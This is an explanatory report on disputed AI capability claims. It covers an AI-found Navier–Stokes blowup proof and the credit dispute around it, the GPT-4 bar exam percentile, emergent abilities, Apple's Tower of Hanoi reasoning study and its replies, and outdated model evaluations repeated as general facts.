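Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure (divided by the density), ν the viscosity and f any outside force, such as gravity. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup or a singularity.

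In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer. The official problem description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, has four versions. A and B state that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, A in infinite space and B in a space that repeats itself. C and D state that some flow breaks down if a smooth outside force is allowed, in the same two settings. Proving any one of the four solves the problem.

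On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The result is a proof of statements C and D in the official problem description. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states in its abstract that for every positive viscosity there is a flow that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time, while its energy stays bounded. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out as it speeds up.

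The difficulty is in keeping the force smooth. Moving the terms around gives

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∇²u + ∇p

so almost any flow satisfies the equations for some force. A mathematician could write down a flow that blows up and read off the force that produces it, but normally this force would blow up too, and infinite speed from an infinite push surprises nobody. OpenAI's proof gives a flow in which the individual terms on the right grow without limit and cancel so exactly that what remains is smooth.

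OpenAI used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Groups of AI agents worked on different versions of the problem, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and took about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. People at OpenAI chose the problems, split the agents into groups, moved them to Navier–Stokes after an early success with related equations, and used the company's Codex tool to pass the best ideas between groups. "AI solved it" is a fair summary of who found the argument, but it leaves out the human direction.

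A computer-checked proof removes most of the usual reasons for doubt. As The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant to prove. In this case it was, so OpenAI had proved what it claimed.

### The word "officially"

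Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* appeared on the day of the announcement. The article was more cautious than its headline and noted that the result still had to survive further scrutiny. It also explained that real fluids are made of molecules, so the singularity has no immediate practical consequences.

Two days later Manlio De Domenico, who writes about complex systems, objected to the headline in *No, AI hasn't officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* (De Domenico, 2026). He noted that the Clay Institute will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. On September 10 the institute still listed the problem as unsolved. De Domenico agreed that the result could be historic, but he thought the accurate description was "a proposed solution,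 with a formal Lean verification".

De Domenico's piece is correct throughout and describes the evidence fairly, so it counts as criticism. But the institute's rules determine when it will award a prize, not whether a theorem is true. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved, in 2002 and 2003, but the institute didn't award the prize until 2010. Under the two-year rule, De Domenico's title could stay accurate until late 2028 however many people checked the proof, and OpenAI had said it didn't intend to claim the prize. A reader who saw only "No, AI hasn't officially solved" could easily believe that the mathematics was in doubt.

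De Domenico criticised Quanta's headline for the same weakness, because most readers see only the headline. His own headline was accurate but likely to mislead. Quanta's turned out to be right, although it was premature by the ordinary standards of science reporting.

### The version without a force

Specialists objected that OpenAI's blowup depended on an outside force. Most of them had been trying to show that a fluid could break down through its own motion. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that OpenAI had settled the Clay Institute's question but that the most important one was still open. On September 17, three mathematicians had posted a proof that OpenAI's blowup disappears when the force is removed, so no extension of the method could answer the question Silvestre considered most important.

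Most other groups were already working on the version without a force before OpenAI's proof, according to Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had himself worked on the version with one. Their preference therefore wasn't goalpost shifting, though some people will call it that. OpenAI did solve the Clay problem, because the published statement had allowed a force since 2000, but describing the result as a full answer to what specialists wanted to know would be an overclaim.

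The remaining question lasted two months. On November 20 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, checked in Lean and written with heavy use of AI. With Matei Coiculescu they released a similar proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. (OpenAI had said in September that its agents had also found an unforced Euler blowup.)

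Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the strategy. It starts by numerically computing a flow that almost solves the equations and repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Tao considered the Euler paper readable. The blowup in the Navier–Stokes paper is proved, but he thought the writing still needed work before it would count as a professionally written proof.

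The objection that OpenAI's method would never reach the main problem was right, but an AI-assisted proof reached it by another route. The same day, Alpöge released an enormous proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, produced by an internal Anthropic model and existing only in Lean. The generalized hypothesis implies the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

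### The dispute over credit

Credit for the September result is still in dispute. According to Quanta, both AI teams relied heavily on a strategy that Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had developed in Madrid. The pair built a singular flow out of infinitely many layers, each with its own smooth force, but the combined force was rough. The remaining step was to make it smooth. Tao (2026) describes the layered construction in terms of the fluid, whose slower motion amplifies small, fast ripples until they take over and the next round begins. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

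Buckmaster and Alpöge did this for the Euler equations, among others, with several AI systems, including OpenAI's Codex. They had a computer-checked proof by August 22. They published it just before midnight on September 7, about twelve hours before OpenAI published, because they had learned that the company had heard about their work. OpenAI acknowledges that it started its own effort on September 1 after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and that they were first to the forced Euler result.

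It is harder to tell whether their work helped OpenAI's model. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that nobody on its side had seen their work before publication, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won* (Wright, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later called it "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months had influenced the system. If the spokesperson is right, the August breakthrough, which falls within those two months, didn't reach the model through training, though older sessions might have. Nobody outside the company can check this without its training records.

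Buckmaster has also said that almost nobody else was taking the route through an outside force, which made OpenAI's choice of it look suspicious. OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the problem to different groups of agents, which would include that route without any tip. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and the Madrid papers were public. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI offered him two ways of sharing the announcement, one of which left out Alpöge's name, and that he refused both. The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. It matters most for other scientists because, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) observed, researchers need to know whether they can safely put unpublished discoveries into the labs' tools.

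### From doubt to alarm

In June, the phrase that spread was about companies overstating their products, but by September mathematicians' public statements expressed worry that the products worked and were improving too fast. On September 11, twenty-five Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which had over 7,000 signatures within a week. Five days after it was published, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent its president *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported their "extreme concern".

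The signatures don't show that mathematicians as a group changed their minds, because the June and September signatories were not all the same people, and a petition doesn't record the views of those who don't sign. Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing the September declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the declaration's objections "will not age well", in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

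People outside the company also exaggerated what the result meant. Buckmaster told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, "I think the game is up", and called racing to solve such problems pointless. He had worked with the models for a year and is one of the best witnesses to what they could do, but that doesn't settle whether people will go on doing mathematics. Wright notes that people still play chess and Go long after machines beat the champions. On September 3, before either team published, Tao (2026) had described a narrower danger, one that doesn't depend on AI being weak or on mathematicians being no longer needed. He warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of new ideas, since the value of the problem lay in the mathematics people would invent to solve it.

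### What the famous cases leave out

Because the claims, replies and withdrawals have dates, case histories like these can show the order of events and how one led to the next. A single case can also refute a sweeping statement. OpenAI's deleted Erdős post shows that companies sometimes withdraw a claim within days, and Bloom's reply to it shows that a critic can reject a company's claim while praising its product. In several episodes, people argued over a word with a wider and a narrower meaning ("solve", "find", "open", "officially"), and the headline or post used the wider one.

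We can't tell from these cases how often any of this happens, because they are famous for having gone wrong or caused a fight. Suppose companies make 1,000 capability claims in a year and exaggerate 100 of them. If one in ten exaggerated claims causes a public dispute, and one in a hundred accurate claims does, the year produces 10 disputes over exaggerated claims and 9 over accurate ones. Someone who knew only about the disputes would think companies exaggerate more than half of their claims, when the true figure is one in ten. Exaggeration can also look rarer than it is, because an exaggerated claim that nobody checks never becomes a public episode.

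People also remember critics' dismissals when later models refute them, but forget most of the sound objections that made a company quietly change a sentence. To measure how often claims and rebuttals hold up, someone would have to list them as they appear, before anyone knows which will become famous, and follow each one to its outcome.

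## Disputed test results that other researchers ran again

Rerunning a disputed test can sometimes settle an argument about a model, but usually it settles only what the model scored, and people go on arguing about what the score means. The fullest recent example is the dispute over a 2025 Apple paper about reasoning models. Two older disputes, about models long since replaced, are simpler and show how much depends on the comparison group and the scoring rule.

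### History: GPT-4 and the bar exam (2023–2024)

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which would-be lawyers take in most American states, and put this at about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213, about the 10th percentile. The phrase that spread was "around the top 10% of test-takers" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2024).

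A percentile depends on who else is in the comparison. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, tried to find the source of OpenAI's percentile for GPT-4 in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024). The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The best match was a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters score lower on average, so GPT-4's 298 points give it a higher percentile among February candidates than among July candidates.

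Martínez found that GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile among people who took the Illinois exam in July. Nobody publishes the full spread of scores for first-time candidates, so he estimated it from their average score (287.6) and New York's pass rate, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. That put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile among them.

The same estimates give GPT-4's rank among people who passed. About 31 percent of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 percent score below GPT-4. Of every 100 candidates, then, about 69 pass, and GPT-4 beat about 31 of those, or 45 percent. Martínez's abstract puts this at the 48th percentile, the figure his table gives for a score of 300. On the essays alone, GPT-4 scored at the 15th percentile of those who passed.

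He also ran the multiple-choice half of the exam again. GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of the questions right over 50 runs, close to the 75.7 percent the original testers had reported. The score depended more on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when the prompt included worked examples.

GPT-4's score on the essay half is less certain. The original testers graded the essays themselves by comparing them with sample answers from Maryland. They didn't have the official grading guide or the training that bar examiners get, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Martínez gave good reasons to doubt the essay score but didn't calculate a new one, so the true score could be higher or lower.

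OpenAI's percentile was hype in the narrow sense, because it was right only for a comparison group that the company hadn't named, and the company had called its percentile estimates conservative. But GPT-4's score is still a clear pass, since pass marks range from 260 to 272, according to Fast Company Middle East. GPT-4 also improved greatly on GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. Live Science's headline, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, also said that the model "didn't even break the 70th percentile". This matches Martínez's estimates, but someone who read only the headline might not realise that GPT-4 had passed.

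### History: emergent abilities (2022–2023)

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that on some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, small models scored near zero and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it, smaller ones lacked it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. The idea appealed both to people who expected great things of the next model and to people who feared it might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

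Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule had created most of the jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only for a fully correct answer. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a few digits), and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰, which is 0.11 at p = 0.80 and 0.60 at p = 0.95. A modest improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden jump in ability.

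The Stanford researchers tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they gave partial credit according to how close each answer was, scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. When they asked many more questions, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a strict multiple-choice grade. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

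A sharp jump in a score is therefore poor evidence that something changed suddenly inside the model. The jump can still matter to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Finding a smooth score afterwards is also easier than choosing one beforehand that predicts when a model will become useful. The reply showed how the jumps arise, but it didn't show that people could have predicted them.

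### Apple's puzzles (June 2025)

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple looked for reasoning tests that models were unlikely to have seen in their training data and that could be made harder in small steps. They chose four puzzles.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player has to move the top N − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and move the N − 1 back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Eight disks need 255, and 15 disks need 32,767.

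In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks in a given order.

The Apple team mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same systems. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. For some measurements they added OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

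On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 and 8 disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, succeeded in 18 percent of its attempts at 8 disks and none at 9. Results were worse on River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and made its first mistake around the fourth crossing.

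Two other findings were harder to explain. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less working, though they had plenty of room left. The team also put the full solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it, but accuracy collapsed at about the same point.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers. They acknowledged in their limitations section that the puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

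### The replies, in order

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper made three main objections, which varied widely in quality.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. Apple had tested the models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which mathematicians had already shown to be unsolvable. The models scored zero for not solving them.

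Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of tokens. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a solution for 15 disks needs roughly 330,000, five times the 64,000-token limit, and no solution above 12 disks fits. But an 8-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4 percent of the limit. Lawsen's comment originally gave a much higher estimate of the tokens needed, which Lawsen corrected after readers objected. In the corrected version, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that models cut their answers short. A user on X had found an output in which a model stopped early with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

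For the last objection, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models had the procedure available, but it isn't evidence that they can carry out 32,767 moves, because the program for 15 disks is the program for 3 disks with one number changed.

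Apple's team answered in a revised version of the paper. They dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the impossible river crossings, but kept the main result because the first errors came early. With 10 disks, which need about 1,000 moves, the first illegal or wrong move usually came within the first 100. With 8 disks, it came at around move 40 of 255. A model that had merely reached its output limit, or stopped to save space, would have written correct moves up to the point where it stopped.

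The team also tested whether random token choice caused the failures. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so an unlucky pick becomes likely over a long answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed at 8 disks when it always took the most probable token. Apple's researchers compared the argument for letting models write programs to a student complaining about an integration exam because software could do the integration.

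In July 2025, a team at the Spanish National Research Council tested the output-limit explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues). They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

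The same team found the opposite on River Crossing. When they used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro could get 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That puzzle is long but not very hard, since one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time in 197 crossings. The model struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle with very few solutions. Apple's revised paper still relied on the failures with three pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with that version. The early failures on River Crossing were therefore specific to the models Apple had tested.

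In October, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) retested models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. No answer was cut off, but the models' accuracy still collapsed by 8 disks, so truncation did not cause the collapse at that size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then eight months old.

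The October team also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disk at a time, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. They expected this to help because the models no longer had to keep track of the disks, but the models did worse than before and got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues took this as evidence that apparent reasoning mostly repeats likely patterns. The experiment is too small to support that conclusion, since each result came from a single run. It also tested the tool only with the ordinary versions of the models, without a reasoning mode.

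### Why a long puzzle fails all at once

The arithmetic from the dispute over emergent abilities, which Lawsen also used, can explain a sudden drop in accuracy here instead of a sudden rise. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the chance that it gets T steps right in a row is pᵀ. The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each disk, so pᵀ stays fairly high for the first few sizes and then drops to almost nothing.

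| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | Chance of a perfect answer if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | below 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A model that makes a mistake on one move in a hundred would collapse at about the same puzzle size as the models Apple tested. Its first mistake would come around move 100 on average, roughly as Apple found with 10 disks. The early errors therefore rule out a lack of room as the cause, but they don't show whether a model lacks the procedure or has it and occasionally slips.

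The same problem undermines a larger study from April 2026. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model that follows a procedure should get worse gradually and one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly. They tested six models on nine puzzles, found abrupt collapse, and concluded that the models depend on brittle shortcuts. But in their section on the Tower of Hanoi, they give the formula pᵀ themselves and note that it leads to "sharp collapse". If occasional slips produce such a collapse, it can't show that the model wasn't following a procedure.

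But independent errors at a constant rate don't explain everything. Apple found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, even though the two puzzles have the same rules. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits the data badly on such repetitive tasks. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model weighs the earlier text build up as the text gets longer, until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token.

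Their formula gives the accuracy for a task of length c using two numbers. One is a noise rate r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200. The curve stays nearly flat at first and then falls quickly, with no point at which the model changes its method. Raju and Netrapalli checked the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the tasks well and failed completely on one. They offer it as an alternative to the "collapse of reasoning", though they also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.)

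If mistakes build up over a long text, cutting the text into short pieces should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to the extreme by making a separate request for every move. Each request contained a description of the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning mode, helped to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

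The voting is what makes this possible. If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves if mistakes are independent. Without voting, a model with the same p would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues also measured the error rate on single moves and found that it hardly changed as they added disks.

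It is harder to say which part of this design prevented the collapse. The Spanish team had also broken the puzzle into short requests, and Apple had supplied the procedure, but neither change worked. Meyerson and colleagues combined both, asked for one move at a time and added voting. More detailed scoring could help separate the causes. In *LEAD* (2026), for instance, the model has to write down both its move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a badly recorded one.

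The million-move result refutes the idea that errors must limit how long a task any system built on LLMs can complete. It doesn't refute Apple's result, because Apple tested what one model could do in one go, while the million-move system used an ordinary program to pass the position from one request to the next and count the votes.

### What held up, and how newer models do

Other researchers reproduced Apple's central measurement. When asked to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models from early and mid-2025 usually failed at around 8 disks, long before they reached their output limits. Nobody has overturned the finding that supplying the procedure didn't help those models. Apple's team withdrew its results for River Crossing with six or more pairs and for Hanoi with more than 12 disks, which were worthless. Critics were right about the impossible puzzles, but their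 explanation based on output limits doesn't account for the failures at around 8 disks.

The suggestion of a fundamental barrier held up worst. It depended on the assumption that the models failed because they couldn't reason, but accumulating errors explain much of the same evidence. It was also a forecast about where the approach was heading, and later results went against it.

Progress has been clearest in planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems, and later added newer models. None of the models could use tools, and a program checked every plan. On 45 Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 19, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35, and the best conventional planning program solved 29. Over all 360 problems, GPT-3.5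 solved none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional program solved 234.

To test whether the models were relying on familiar words such as "block" and "truck", Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. The number of problems solved fell from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, but only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's working showed that it often recognised the disguised puzzle, including Blocks World. It never recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, but did nearly as well on those as before.

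The advantage doesn't extend to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where the best conventional program solved 22 of 45 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15. The conventional programs run on a single processor and usually finish within seconds, while the LLMs need large clusters of specialised chips. Still, GPT-5 wrote one correct plan of 1,729 steps, far longer than the 255 moves at which the models Apple tested had failed.

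Newer models can still fail at long puzzles, at least when a single answer has to contain every move. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, and report the same pattern that Apple found, with high accuracy followed by a sudden drop that often exceeds 50 percentage points. This weakness didn't stop AI systems from doing difficult reasoning by other means. OpenAI's agents, working in large groups and with tools, found their Navier–Stokes proof 15 months after Apple's paper.

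### How the press and commentators reported the paper

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, wrote the most prominent response, "A Knockout Blow for LLMs", in *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that if models like Claude and o3 couldn't solve a problem that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957, their chances of reaching human-level general intelligence seemed "truly remote". Apple's data on four puzzles could hardly support that forecast.

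Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point to newspaper coverage that took the same view, in The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal. The Guardian's article, "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do", was an opinion column by Marcus, so it repeated his criticism rather than giving the newspaper's own judgement. Its headline was also misleading, because the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, as a child can, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five. The models failed on puzzles that take 127 or 255 moves without an error. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon", although Apple's researchers had tested models that were already on sale and made no forecast about superintelligence.

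According to the Spanish team, critics treated Apple's results as proof that the models were "mere stochastic parrots", while defenders rejected the study as flawed. Critics could point to the failures at 8 disks, and defenders to the impossible river crossings. Apple's team is partly responsible for this split, because it measured how often models solved puzzles but called the paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, which is a claim about how the models produce their answers. Lawsen's title overstated the opposite case. A reader who saw only *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* would assume that the collapse itself was a mistake, but the text acknowledges that it happened before the models reached their limits.

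Marcus acknowledged a weakness in the argument, that many people also make mistakes with 8 disks. He answered that people invented computers to do exactly this kind of long, tedious calculation. That is a reasonable standard for a machine, but the models in Lawsen's small test met it by writing a program that did the calculation.

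## Old and narrow findings repeated as general facts

Apple's researchers named the models they tested, but people who repeat a result often leave out the model, the date or the conditions. A finding about a few systems then sounds like a fact about AI in general. Bowman gave the first systematic account of how researchers do this with findings about what systems fail to do. The examples predate ChatGPT and come from natural language processing, the field that produced LLMs.

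### Failures that outlived the systems

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested question-answering systems with a program that added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The additions fooled many of the best systems but not people. The strongest system scored 81 out of 100 on the original passages, 39 on one version of the attack and 50 on another.

By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on the same two test sets, cutting the error rate by about half. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited work. XLNet scored 89 on the ordinary questions, so the attack still lowered its score by 20 points on one set and 12 on the other. Linzen could have said that distracting text still hurt newer systems, but the 2017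 paper couldn't show how much.

Bowman also drew a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which was released in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, and at another conference late that year it was two years.

Careful analysis takes time, and researchers often choose an old model to reproduce earlier results, though some newer models would have run with almost the same code. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance while the newer DeBERTa got 96 percent. Reviewers of this research will compare the latest systems' successes with older models' failures, and may wrongly conclude that the successes aren't real.

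Bowman's examples show that respected researchers made this mistake, but not how often, because Bowman searched for misleading citations. The conference sample was random, but it included only ten papers and measured how old the models were, not whether anyone drew a false conclusion.

### Tests made of a model's own mistakes

Researchers also misread scores from adversarial test sets, which people make by writing questions, testing them on a particular model, and keeping the ones it gets wrong.

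Suppose Model A answers 90 percent of 10,000 questions correctly, and the 1,000 it misses become a test. Model A scores zero on that test. Model B, which is equally accurate overall, scores 90 percent if its mistakes are unrelated to Model A's and 50 percent if it shares half of them. The score depends heavily on how much the two models' mistakes overlap, so it is a poor measure of either model's ability.

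People often disagree about what a sentence implies, so a test writer could make a careful person score zero too by including only the questions on which that person disagreed with the majority.

Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but Bowman found papers that cited the scores without mentioning how the questions were chosen. One paper used the scores to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation". The test could show only that sentences with negation sometimes led a model to a wrong answer.

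### An argument about meaning

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training a model on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Bowman accepts this if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it, since a system trained only on text has no access to that relation.

By this definition, though, a translation program works without meaning even if it translates well by using a detailed internal model of the world. The argument therefore doesn't predict how well a model will do on any text-only task. It also supports no strong prediction about models that learn from images as well.

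Bender and Koller's argument was about what training on text can teach in principle, but some papers cite it as a finding about performance. A 2020 paper by Utama and colleagues cited it for the claim that large models exploit biased patterns in the data instead of understanding language better. A 2021 paper by Jang and Lukasiewicz cited it as showing that nobody can learn meaning from the form of sentences, and then proposed a new training technique that still used only form. This makes a claim about every text-only system look like a fault that engineers could fix, but if Bender and Koller are right, no technique that uses only form can help.

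### How old the evidence is now

Three groups measured the lag again in 2026, with much larger samples than Bowman's. Gabashvili (*When Technology Outruns Science*, 2026) collected 1,845 publications that tested LLMs, many of them in medicine, and recorded the age of the newest model in each.

| Year of publication | Median age of newest model tested | Share published after a successor came out |
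|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026 (to November) | 531 days | 97% |

A median of about 17 months is shorter than Bowman's three years, although the fields differ. But companies now replace models so quickly that nearly every paper describes one that already has a successor. Faster peer review would help only a little, because the median journal article tested a model that was already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. Publication took another 137 days. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for review, tested much newer models.

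*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found the longest delays after a model's release in experimental studies, which otherwise provide the strongest evidence. The median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Half of the trials that named a model didn't report which version they had used.

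They blame the choice of model rather than the length of trials. In their data, 62 percent of randomised trials tested a family of models whose developer had stopped updating it, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no more than other work. But that comparison includes only 22 trials, and it doesn't separate the two explanations well. A team that started a trial in 2023 with GPT-3.5, then the standard ChatGPT model, would count as having chosen a discontinued family because the trial took so long.

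Age is also a crude measure of a model's ability, because a company may release a weak, cheap model on the same day as a strong one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) therefore used Epoch AI's combined index of ability, on which GPT-5 scores 150. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluated LLMs in medicine, law, coding, education and other subjects, and could place 12,668 of them on the index. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

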